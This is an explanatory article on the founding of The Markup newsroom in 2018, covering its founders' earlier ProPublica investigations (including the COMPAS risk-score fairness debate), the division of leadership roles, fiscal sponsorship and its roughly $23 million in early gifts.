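# The founding of The Markup and its early funding

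## The investigations Angwin and Larson did before The Markup, 2010 to early 2018

The Markup is a nonprofit newsroom in New York that investigates how companies and governments use technology. The journalists Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson founded it in 2018 with Sue Gardner, who had run the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. Angwin and Larson brought a way of reporting they had practised together for about four years at ProPublica, an older nonprofit newsroom.

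A nonprofit newsroom has no owners to pay and gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. This suits investigative reporting, which costs more than other journalism. Investigative reporting also draws very small audiences, as Gardner told Schmidt (2018) in *Watch out, algorithms*, an interview for the journalism site Nieman Lab.

In a data-driven investigation, reporters collect or build a dataset to test a hypothesis, instead of relying on interviews and documents alone. An interview can establish that something happened to one person, but finding out how often it happens, and to whom, takes a dataset. In the same interview, Angwin complained that ordinary newsrooms do this in the wrong order. A reporter gathers anecdotes, forms a view, and only then orders data from the data desk "like it's a hamburger". If the data doesn't support the story, a fight follows, but more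 often nobody has collected the data at all. She wanted someone with technical and statistical skills in the investigation from the first day, when the question was still open.

She had first built such a team in 2010, at The Wall Street Journal. According to Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018), the team paired programmers with journalists and produced "What They Know", a three-year series on the growing business of tracking people and using their data. Angwin had a mathematics degree and an MBA, and had covered business before she turned to privacy. In 2014 she moved to ProPublica and built a similar team there. Larson handled the programming for much of its work. He had written for The Nation, had joined ProPublica as a web developer and data scientist, and was one of the core reporters on the archive of secret documents that Edward Snowden took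 from the US National Security Agency. The team consisted of the two of them, a half-time programmer and, at times, a researcher.

### The COMPAS study

The team's best-known investigation was into COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Angwin knew little about criminal justice when she started. She later wrote in The Markup that she had been shocked to learn courts used such software, and had doubted it could work because Google's advertising system classified her as a man. She decided to test one of these programs. Two years later, on 23 May 2016, ProPublica published the team's findings in *Machine Bias*.

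Northpointe, the for-profit company that sold COMPAS, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The questions asked whether a parent had ever gone to jail or prison, for example, and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs, but none asked about race. Northpointe would not disclose the calculation, so the reporters could only look for bias by comparing the scores with what people did afterwards.

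The article opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, and he got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. The case against COMPAS rests on the dataset. The two arrests make an effective opening but are weak evidence, because anyone who looks can find similar pairs in the results of any imperfect forecast.

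ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodology article published with the story, describes how the team did its analysis. They chose Broward County because it was large, used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and was in a state with strong open-records laws. Through a public records request to the sheriff's office, they got the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

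To find out who had reoffended, they downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some false matches. The team found an error rate of 3.75 per cent in a random sample of 400 cases. To identify the case that had led to a score, they looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, for a crime committed after the original one. They did not count traffic tickets, some municipal violations or arrests for missing a court hearing. They took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which says that the score predicts new offences over that period.

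For its central comparison, ProPublica says it removed everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people. Of these, 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. The published counts for the two groups follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
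| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants (about 45 per cent) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (about 23 per cent). These shares are the false positive rates, and the gap between them was ProPublica's headline result. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, as 48 per cent of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

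The two groups look much alike when the calculation starts from the score. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, 1,369 reoffended, about 63 per cent. Of the 854 white defendants with such a score, 505 did, about 59 per cent. These percentages are the score's predictive value. The 805 Black defendants who had a medium or high score but did not reoffend make up 45 per cent of all Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37 per cent of all Black defendants with a medium or high score. Most of the argument that followed was about which of those two totals matters.

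### The argument over bias

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique. It mainly argued that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants, and that a test with this property is unbiased. According to the company, the unequal errors were to be expected from a fair scoring rule when the groups have different distributions of scores.

A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came in September 2016 from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Among people with high scores, 73 per cent of white and 75 per cent of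 Black defendants were arrested again. Adding race to the score did not significantly improve the prediction.

Their other criticisms varied in strength. They were right that ProPublica had relied on a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though trivial differences tend to pass it in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the reoffending scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county. Finally, they argued that grouping medium scores with high ones turned a three-level estimate of risk into a yes-or-no prediction. Their own tables weaken that objection. When they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell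 to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose to nearly three to one.

ProPublica replied to Northpointe in July 2016 and stood by its findings. It argued that judges might reasonably care about predictive value, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of a wrong label. It also relied on a regression, which estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later outcome. The regression does not settle the disagreement but restates it, because it compares the scores of people with the same outcome, while the critics compared the outcomes of people with the same score. Two people who both avoid arrest for two years may still have differed in their risk, and an accurate score would reflect that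 difference.

Mathematics settled part of it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper first posted in October 2016, used an identity that ties the quantities together:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate, PPV the predictive value, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score. The letter *p* stands for the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends. In the Broward data *p* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so the first factor is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Suppose a vendor built a score that had a predictive value of 60 per cent and missed 35 per cent of reoffenders in both groups. By the identity, the false positive rates would be about 46 per cent for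 Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. The vendor could bring both rates to 30 per cent and keep the same predictive value, but the score would then give a high score to only 42 per cent of Black reoffenders, against 69 per cent of white ones. If the base rates differ and the score produces some false positives, a score with equal predictive value in both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

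Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off between low and high. They required calibration within each group (30 per cent of people given a 30 per cent risk reoffend). They also required the average score for reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If reoffenders average *y* and non-reoffenders average *x*, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The paper also showed that if the conditions hold only approximately, prediction must still be close to perfect or the base rates close to equal.

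So ProPublica and Northpointe had both reported true figures, and no redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied both while arrest rates differed and prediction stayed imperfect. The gap in false positives therefore does not by itself show that anything in the formula worked against Black defendants, but it can still harm them. Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the high-score and low-score penalties. If everyone with a medium or high score spent 100 days in jail and everyone with a low score spent none, the Broward figures would mean an average of 45 days for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 days for white defendants who did not.

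The reporters covered these results themselves at the end of 2016, in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. By then, four groups of scholars had independently reached the same conclusion. Chouldechova had also reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants, so a high score no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used COMPAS. Angwin later wrote in The Markup that "Machine Bias" had proved the tool was biased, which is true under only one of the two definitions of bias.

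More recent work tends to find the debate too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) regards error rates as a useful warning sign but asks whether jailing people for predicted crimes would be just even if the racial gap disappeared. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls the Broward data "widely used and widely criticized", partly because of biases in how they were collected and measured.

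### Facebook advertising and car insurance

The team applied the same approach to companies. It found that Facebook let advertisers keep people of certain races and ages from seeing housing and job ads, and target users in a category called "Jew haters". ProPublica also built the Facebook Political Ad Collector, a tool that gathered the political ads Facebook showed its users.

For the car insurance investigation, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums across postcodes where insurers paid out similar amounts in claims. They concluded that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more than drivers in white areas with the same risk. Because the comparison held risk roughly fixed from the start, it left less room than the COMPAS one for the objection that the groups simply differ. The industry still disputed the findings, with James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute attacking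 both the method and the conclusions. ProPublica and Consumer Reports published a rebuttal accusing Lynch of errors of his own, which Insurance Journal printed unedited in *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017).

### What donors could see

When Angwin and Larson left ProPublica in April 2018, they had raised no money and their own newsroom had published nothing, but donors could judge them by their earlier work. The Markup (2018) introduced itself that September with an announcement that cited the Facebook, sentencing and insurance investigations by subject. In it, Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, who was giving $20 million, said he had long followed and admired the founders' work. Alberto Ibargüen, president of the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, said few people were better equipped to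 tell the story of technology's effects.

Donors say such things in press releases, so the statements don't show how either man decided. Still, the investigations were a better basis for a gift than most new organisations can offer. They had drawn detailed attacks from a software vendor and an insurance institute, and ProPublica had published the COMPAS data and calculations, so anyone with doubts could check the work, as several academics had done. Gardner proposed using the money to scale up this model. A reporter, a programmer and some part-time help had made it work inside an established newsroom that somebody else ran. The founders now wanted about twenty people and an organisation of their own.

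## Leaving ProPublica, recruiting Sue Gardner and planning the newsroom, 2018

Angwin told Schmidt that she and Larson had discussed housing the bigger team at ProPublica, but that everyone eventually agreed she should do it on her own. Their small team would have become a newsroom of 20, which she thought was a significant commitment for ProPublica. She called the parting sad but not angry, and still described her old post as the best job in journalism. This is her account alone, and she gave it while launching an organisation that would need the goodwill of other newsrooms.

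Angwin and Larson left ProPublica before they had raised any money because it also relies on donations. Asking foundations to fund a new newsroom while still employed there could have meant competing with ProPublica for money, and Angwin thought that would have been inappropriate. She and Larson thought somebody would hire them if they failed.

Nieman Lab reported their plans on 12 April 2018, the week Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress about the company's failure to protect its users' data. Angwin described two lines of work in an email to CNN, which Roush quoted in *ProPublica reporters to start newsroom focused on tech investigations*. The newsroom would investigate the technology platforms, as the pair had done with Facebook's advertising, and technology's wider effects, as they had done with criminal justice and car insurance. They also planned to build software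 tools for the public and to have an office in New York and a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two programmers, Surya Mattu and Madeleine Varner, left ProPublica with them.

### Sue Gardner and the division of roles

Neither Angwin nor Larson had run a newsroom at this level, as Larson later acknowledged in a post that Roush (2019) excerpted in *New Markup editor Larson*. Gardner had already run two sizeable organisations. According to McGill University, she worked as a journalist for a decade and in 2003 became head of CBC.CA, the website of Canada's public broadcaster (other accounts give 2006). The Markup credited her with making CBC.CA the country's most popular news site. She started advising the Wikimedia Foundation in 2007, and the board had made her executive director by that December, when The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, ran its *Gardner interview* (2007). She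 stayed until 2014.

By The Markup's account, the foundation's yearly revenue grew from $1.5 million to $76 million under her leadership. The second figure looks too high for her time there. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Audit Report FY 13 14* records donations of $49.6 million for the year to June 2014, her last. Civic Intelligence, a site that publishes details from charities' tax returns, lists revenue of $78.1 million for the following year, much closer to The Markup's figure. Growth of about thirtyfold, instead of fiftyfold, is still remarkable, and the two reporters had no money, so they needed this experience most. The Markup also mentioned that she had protected organisations against censorship and intimidation, which was useful experience for a newsroom that expected to anger large companies. In 2012 she had led Wikipedia's blackout in protest at a US anti-piracy bill.

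Sources disagree about when Gardner joined. *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), a Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article that drew on Gardner's notes, points to February 2018. Schmidt placed her arrival around the April departure, and Nieman Lab's report that month named only Angwin and Larson. In a letter to Craig Newmark, printed in CJR's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019), Angwin wrote that she was already meeting donors when she recruited Gardner. If Angwin did no fundraising while at ProPublica, that suggests she recruited Gardner after leaving. But Angwin may have met donors without asking them for anything, and Gardner may have agreed to join before anyone announced it, so both dates remain possible.

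The founders announced their titles in September. Gardner, the executive director, would build the organisation and look for a lasting source of income. Angwin, the editor-in-chief, would lead the journalism and hire the reporters. Larson was managing editor. In *The Markup: AMA with Jeff Larson* (2018), where he answered readers' questions for the European Journalism Centre, he said he was excited to build "a pipeline of collaborations" between data journalists like himself and reporters like Angwin.

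Angwin's job was less clearly defined. Gardner told CJR that a start-up's editor-in-chief also has to help with decisions about design, technical systems, distribution, revenue and licensing, and that Angwin left much of this to Larson. Angwin considered "evangelism" for The Markup a key part of her role, and it took her to many conferences.

The founders also put off deciding who would be in charge. *Angwin: I made a founders mistake with Markup* (Roush, 2019) excerpts Angwin's account from a 2019 interview with Kara Swisher of the technology site Recode. Angwin said she had recruited Gardner as a business partner, and that they did not discuss their roles until a couple of weeks before they closed Newmark's gift. Gardner then said she would quit unless she became chief executive and Angwin's boss. Angwin agreed because she was afraid of losing the money if she had to go back to the donors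 with a different team. She asked for an employment contract that would protect her from dismissal at will, and said Gardner promised one but wanted to close the gift first.

Angwin made the same claim in her letter to Newmark and stressed how hard it had been to give up control of a project she had spent years conceiving. She admitted to Swisher that she hadn't wanted most of the business work anyway. Both accounts date from April 2019, after Angwin and Gardner had fallen out. CJR's report of Gardner's side does not include a reply from her about the ultimatum. Gardner said that she had offered Angwin a contract and had offered to pay for a lawyer to help negotiate it, but that Angwin did not pursue it until near the end. Angwin said she began working on the contract in January 2019 and that a disagreement over her job description caused the delay. In either version, Angwin had accepted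 a boss on her own project before she had written terms for her own job.

### The editorial plan

The founders wanted the whole newsroom to work as their ProPublica team had, starting each story with a hypothesis. *Journalists Unveil The Markup to Investigate Tech Algorithms* (2018), ETCentric's summary of a New York Times report, gives an example from ProPublica, where the team hypothesised that Facebook allowed racist housing ads and tested this by buying ads on the site. A few purchases are enough for such a test, because a single accepted ad shows that the company allows it. Measuring how many landlords place such ads would take a much larger dataset.

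A programmer would then work with the journalist on the story from start to finish. Angwin told Recode in September 2018, in an interview excerpted on Talking Biz News, that half the staff would be programmers and half journalists, and that this would be very expensive. But she was not mainly looking for heavy programming skills. She told Schmidt that she wanted people who would let the data guide them, and that people with unusual backgrounds were often good at this. Mattu and Varner had both studied art and taught themselves to program.

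Most of the work would go into collecting data that nobody had published. Angwin argued that most important questions have no data because there is no political will to gather it. For example, what happened on Facebook during elections stayed unknown because Facebook would have had to reveal it and had no reason to. She contrasted her plan with ordinary data journalism, which she said had long meant analysing existing datasets, and gave the example of FiveThirtyEight, a site known for its statistical analysis of opinion polls. She disliked the term "data journalism" for her own work but had not found a better one.

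She did not think every story needed a large dataset. Reporters would still have to interview people before they could ask a sensible question. In a farewell letter in The Markup (2023), she pointed out that one secret court document from Edward Snowden had been enough to prove that US intelligence agencies were collecting Americans' call logs. She added that a small sample can also be enough to study a large system.

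The reporters would publish the limitations of their evidence with each finding. They would also ask academics and other specialists for advice on each investigation, since Angwin regarded herself and her colleagues as amateurs in statistics. In 2018 she had not decided whether to make these advisers a formal group.

The Markup planned to let other outlets republish its stories under a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse published work, and to work with large media organisations on big investigations. ProPublica already did both. Angwin doubted that The Markup's own site would attract much traffic in its first five years, so the reporting would have to reach most of its readers elsewhere. She also hoped that other newsrooms would copy The Markup's method, as they had copied FiveThirtyEight's.

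### Scientific method in place of objectivity

Angwin based these steps on a broader criticism of objectivity, which she told Schmidt had been "a false god for journalism for a long time". She thought it had begun as a decent idea but had led reporters to treat two sides as equal when the evidence for them was not. She wanted the scientific method to guide journalism instead. A reporter would state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and tell readers how much evidence there was on each side and what its limitations were. She compared this to climate science, whose findings are well accepted but still come with stated limitations.

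She was mainly rejecting the habit of balancing one quotation against another. An impartial test of a claim is close to what many people mean by objectivity. The idea was not new. The Markup's later ethics policy opened with a quotation from Philip Meyer's book *Precision Journalism* and borrowed his argument that a scientific method lets others trace a journalist's errors.

The method has less to offer in her own example, an accusation then in the news that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had harassed a woman. A reporter following her approach would write that the evidence so far came from one or two people. That is more informative than an accusation followed by a denial, but readers still wouldn't know whom to believe, and the reporter couldn't gather a larger sample of a single past event.

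The method also gives little guidance on what to test or how to measure it. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides had correct figures but disagreed about which measure of bias mattered, and more data would not have settled that. Larson told the European Journalism Centre that in the risk score, hate speech and car insurance investigations, the team had a hypothesis, looked at the data "and it panned out". Scientists are known to leave results unpublished when they find nothing, and a newsroom that looks for wrongdoing has the same incentive to drop a failed hypothesis. In 2018 the founders did not explain publicly what they would do with failed hypotheses.

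### Two descriptions of the mission

The founders described their purpose in two ways in the same week. In a press release on 23 September, they said The Markup would illuminate "how powerful institutions are using technology in ways that impact people and society". In the mission statement that Schmidt quoted on 24 September, they promised journalism that "reveals the societal harms of technology" and undertook to hold powerful people to account, bring about reforms and "raise the cost of bad behavior".

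The press release did not say whether those effects were good or bad, but in the mission statement the founders assumed harm and named the results they wanted. That is awkward for a newsroom that promises to base its conclusions on data. Still, many investigative reporters hope for reforms, and they can look for harm without inventing it. ProPublica's reporters had also looked for harm in their investigations.

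The contrast between the two camps was also blurred. The press release quoted Larson saying that The Markup would "raise the cost of bad behavior", while Gardner said in it that public debate was failing because people understood too little about new technologies. She told The New York Times, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *New Web Site Will Team Journalists With Programmers*, that these people included some who worked for the technology companies. The sharpest wording came from a funder, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, whose *AI Initiative Incubates The Markup, a New Investigative Journalism Venture* described the newsroom's subject as institutions "using and abusing technology in ways that harm real people and damage society".

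These differences attracted little notice until the founders disagreed over advocacy in 2019. Larson then repeated the line about the cost of bad behaviour as evidence that nothing had changed. In her letter to Newmark, Angwin recalled a vision of "meaningful data-centered journalism about the impact of technology on society". The 2018 mission statement also used the phrase "meaningful data-centered journalism", but it had "reveals the societal harms" where she wrote "about the impact".

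### Staff, output and launch date

In September 2018 The Markup said it would hire two dozen journalists for its New York office and launch its website in early 2019. Angwin spoke of 20 people that week, and Larson later wrote that the plan had been to launch with an editorial staff of 24. According to ETCentric, the journalists would cover three broad topics: profiling software that discriminates against the poor and other vulnerable groups; online bots, scams and misinformation; and the power of technology companies.

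Larson wanted to publish an investigation a month and smaller stories every day. The daily stories would explain technology's effects to ordinary readers, and the newsroom would mostly leave breaking news to larger competitors. If the 24 people included the programmers, they would form twelve pairs, and each pair could spend a year on its investigation. That is a comfortable pace for such work, but the same people would also have had to produce the daily stories. The team at ProPublica had not had to do both.

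The plan to launch in early 2019 was harder to defend. Angwin and Larson had chosen that date in April, before they had any money, and they kept to it when they announced the large gifts in late September. Besides the founders, Larson named only Mattu, Varner and the reporter Lauren Kirchner as already working on investigations. The founders had a few months to recruit most of a newsroom, train it in an unfamiliar method and finish enough stories to launch.

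## Who paid for the start, and on what terms, 2018

The founders' first money was a $750,000 seed grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab that did research and made grants. The initiative said the grant had supported the founding team through 2018, and that "lightweight, nimble funding" of this kind was one of its missions. At the rate the founders later planned to spend, the grant would have run the full newsroom for less than seven weeks. It mattered more than its size suggests because Angwin and Larson had given up their salaries that April with nothing to replace them.

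The Markup announced its large gifts on 23 September 2018, the day Newmark discussed his giving at a National Press Club lunch. Newmark gave $20 million and the Knight Foundation gave $2 million. The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the AI Initiative jointly gave another $1 million, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the New York Times report, *News Site to Investigate Big Tech, Helped by Craigslist Founder*. Detrick (2018), in *Craig Newmark Is Funding a Major New Media Venture*, seems to count Ford's gift separately from the $1 million but gives no amount for it. Benton's version fits the $23 million total that Schmidt put to Gardner that week.

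The $1 million probably included the seed grant, since the AI Initiative mentioned no other gift of its own. That would leave $250,000 for Ford and MacArthur together. The MacArthur Foundation's *NEO Philanthropy*, a list of its grants to the charity that received money for The Markup, includes a one-year grant of $100,000 in 2018 to help launch the newsroom. Ford would then have given about $150,000, though only subtraction supports that figure. The Ford Foundation's public database displays only active grants, according to its *Grants database FAQs*, so a small grant from 2018 would probably no longer appear.

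| Funder | Amount | Share of $23 million |
|---|---|---|
| Craig Newmark | $20,000,000 | 87.0% |
| Knight Foundation | $2,000,000 | 8.7% |
| AI Initiative (seed grant) | $750,000 | 3.3% |
| Ford Foundation (by subtraction) | $150,000 | 0.7% |
| MacArthur Foundation | $100,000 | 0.4% |

The funding was less broad than the list of five donors suggests. Without Newmark's gift, the founders would have had $3 million, enough for a little over six months at their planned rate of spending. Knight also helped to finance the AI Initiative, along with the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, so it contributed to two of the five gifts.

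Angwin told Schmidt that the founders had "about four years of funding" and invited readers to contribute to the fifth. Spread over four years, $23 million comes to $5.75 million a year, or about $240,000 for each of the 24 journalists they planned to hire, but that money also had to cover the office, lawyers, computing and Gardner's search for income. The four-year figure was a rough estimate given in an interview. Slow hiring would make the money last longer, but the team had already spent some of the seed grant, which would shorten the period.

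MacArthur's entry also describes the work it was funding as "data-centered reporting on the societal harms of new technologies". MacArthur expected the journalism to influence policymaking and hold the technology sector to account. Angwin later reminded Newmark that everything the founders had given donors stressed investigative reporting and data. MacArthur's description shows that at least one donor understood the project to involve both data and the harms of technology.

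### NEO Philanthropy as fiscal sponsor

MacArthur paid its grant to NEO Philanthropy, a New York charity, because NEO was The Markup's fiscal sponsor. In the United States, donors can generally deduct gifts only to recognised charities, and foundations must make extra checks before giving to anyone else. A new organisation may wait months for recognition, but a fiscal sponsor lets it start sooner. Donors give to the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project, pays the bills, keeps the accounts and reports to the funders, usually for a percentage of the money. If the project later becomes a charity itself, the sponsor can hand over any remaining money.

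The arrangement continued after 2018. The Ford Foundation still recorded a grant for The Markup under NEO's name in October 2019. It first named a separate company, The Markup News, Inc., as the recipient in a grant approved in April 2020.

In the fullest form of sponsorship, the project has no legal existence of its own, the sponsor employs the staff, and the sponsor's board is responsible for everything the project does. In a looser form, the founders set up a company and the sponsor passes grants on to it. The Markup probably had the fuller form, with no board of its own and journalists who were legally NEO's employees. In her letter to Newmark in CJR, Angwin wrote that she would ask NEO's board to review Gardner's attempt to remove her. If The Markup had had its own board, she would presumably have gone there first.

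A board normally appoints the executive director, approves the budget and hears disputes between senior people. NEO's board could do this for The Markup, but it was also responsible for many other projects. MacArthur's list shows that NEO hosted campaigns and funds for voting rights, immigrants and juvenile justice. NEO's directors had no particular reason to know how an editor and an executive director should divide responsibility for a newsroom. Newmark had paid for nearly everything but, as a donor, had no formal say. Gardner therefore had no one supervising her closely, at a time when Angwin had no contract.

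This arrangement was ordinary for a project a few months old, and it let the founders accept foundation money in their first year. It is harder to defend for an organisation with $23 million. The founders could have set up an advisory board under NEO, with an agreed role in disputes, without waiting for charitable status.

### Newmark's pledge and its payment

The Markup called Newmark's $20 million a donation, and The New York Times' *Craig Newmark, Newspaper Villain, Is Working to Save Journalism* (2018) reported that October that he had given it. But Angwin's letter uses the word "pledged". A pledge is a promise to pay, often in instalments over several years, and a donor who loses confidence can withhold the later ones. Even if the promise is legally binding, few charities want to sue their largest supporter. The difference matters because The Markup was counting on this one gift for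 87 per cent of its money.

Craig Newmark makes some of his gifts through a private foundation, the Craig Newmark Foundation. GrantExec's *Craig Newmark Foundation*, a page from a database for grant seekers, shows 13 grants totalling $32.1 million in the foundation's tax returns for what appears to be 2018. (GrantExec labels the row 2019, but the assets match the foundation's balance at the end of 2018.) The largest grant was exactly $20 million.

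That looks like The Markup's money, but Newmark also gave $20 million in 2018 to the City University of New York's journalism school, which now bears his name. The foundation cannot have paid both gifts in full that year, because only $12.1 million remained for the other twelve grants. In 2019 it made seven grants totaling $12.0 million, and neither NEO nor The Markup is among the recipients listed by Siviq, a site that republishes tax data.

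The returns show that this foundation paid no instalment directly to The Markup or NEO in 2019, but they do not establish when the $20 million arrived or whether all of it did. The foundation did not necessarily pay it all in 2018, because Newmark evidently had other ways to pay, or paid some gifts in other years. Inside Philanthropy's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies* reports that he gave $5 million to the Poynter Institute, a journalism training centre, in 2019, and that gift is also missing from the foundation's 2019 list.

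### Why Newmark gave

Newmark made his fortune from craigslist, whose mostly free classified ads took business from newspapers that had relied on such ads to fund reporting. He rejects the view, held by many people, that his gifts to journalism are amends. In an interview with Quartz, *The endgame of Craigslist founder’s $85 million in donations to journalism*, he traced his interest to a school history teacher, Anton Schulzki, who taught him that a trustworthy press is "the immune system of democracy". He thought craigslist had probably had some effect on newspapers but said, relying on industry analysts, that their decline began with television news in the 1950s.

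One of those analysts, Thomas Baekdal, told The New York Times that newspapers had kept classified ads scarce and expensive to support journalism that lost money, and that somebody was bound to find a cheaper way. The Times partly agreed but thought that a free service had surely sped up the change. Both views can be true, and neither establishes Newmark's motives, which only he can know directly.

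He said he admired the work Angwin and Larson had done at ProPublica, which he already funded. In The Markup's announcement, he described himself as a news consumer looking for journalism he could trust, and he thought the newsroom would meet "a largely unmet need".

The size of the gift is more surprising. *A Tech Billionaire Takes on... Tech* (2018) reports that he had given more than $60 million to the press by October 2018, so about a third of it went to a newsroom that had published nothing. A month before the announcement, he had given $1 million to Mother Jones. In 2019 his foundation gave $1 million to ProPublica, which had a decade of investigations behind it. The Star Tribune called his $6 million gift to Consumer Reports the largest donation in the history of that organisation, which dates from 1936. By the time of the Quartz interview, his total for journalism had passed $85 million.

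Newmark described a fairly informal way of choosing recipients. Most approached him, or he met them at conferences and invited a proposal. He then considered how the proposal fitted with existing efforts, sometimes asked people in the news business, and looked for applicants willing to work with other newsrooms. The Markup's planned partnerships would have helped it on the last point. He later said of his grant-making in general, "I used to wing it" (*Craigslist Founder Signs Giving Pledge and Narrows Focus*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026).

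Newmark tried not to interfere after giving money. He told Quartz that by default he gave unrestricted grants, which recipients can spend as they like, and that in journalism he followed the American Press Institute's advice to funders to be hands-off and transparent. Poynter's *Newmark’s gift to Mother Jones follows threats to journalism, factual information* (2018) reports his view that a donor who steers a grant too closely can change the recipient's mission, and that an obsession with measuring results can make the money less effective. Mother Jones's publisher summed up the terms of its gift as putting the money wherever it was needed most.

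The Markup's announcement mentions no conditions either, so its $20 million may well have come on similar terms. Such terms are close to ideal for a newsroom, because a donor who cannot direct spending has less power over stories. They also meant that Newmark probably could not enforce the mission the founders had described to him. Angwin later invoked that description as a promise to him.

Newmark and the founders also differed in temperament. Newmark told Quartz that he had once been confrontational and, even when he was right, ineffective. He now preferred to appeal to people's goodwill, and praised "quiet back-channel diplomacy" between the technology platforms and their critics. The founders wanted companies to face greater consequences for bad behaviour. A donor can support both approaches, but Newmark's funding did not mean that he wanted to fight Facebook.

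Several of the outlets that covered these gifts had the same donors, so their coverage calls for some caution. Nieman Lab disclosed past support from Knight. Poynter and CJR disclosed support from Newmark, who also sat on CJR's Board of Overseers. The main amounts are reliable, since The Markup and the AI Initiative published the same figures for Newmark and Knight. Descriptions of the donors' motives come mostly from the donors.

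### No advertising, and no corporate or government money

Angwin told Schmidt that The Markup had ruled out advertising and would take no money from companies or governments. The newsroom would be investigating both, and much online advertising depends on the tracking she had exposed at The Wall Street Journal.

The rule covered companies but not the people who had grown rich from them. Newmark's money came from craigslist, and Hoffman, one of the AI Initiative's backers, had co-founded LinkedIn. Craigslist carries housing and job ads, the same kinds that Angwin and Larson had investigated at Facebook. Investigating craigslist would have been a hard test of the newsroom's independence, and the founders did not explain in the announcement how they would handle it. Still, a private donation already made without conditions is safer than advertising that a company can cancel after a critical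 story.

### Gardner's plan for lasting income

Gardner saw the $23 million as giving The Markup time to find more permanent funding. She planned to spend about two years trying out sources of income and then "double down" on whichever worked. She had done the same at the Wikimedia Foundation from 2007, testing large individual gifts, foundation grants, small donations from many people, and earned income. Small donations worked best there, as she had hoped from the start.

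She preferred them for a reason beyond the money. She told Schmidt that journalism is best when its users pay for it, because the newsroom's interests then match theirs. But few people read long investigations, so she also wanted to raise money from people who would never read The Markup, arguing that they benefit anyway. Her example was the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, on whose board she sat. She argued that its reporters hold powerful people to account and that everybody gains from this, including people who have never read its stories.

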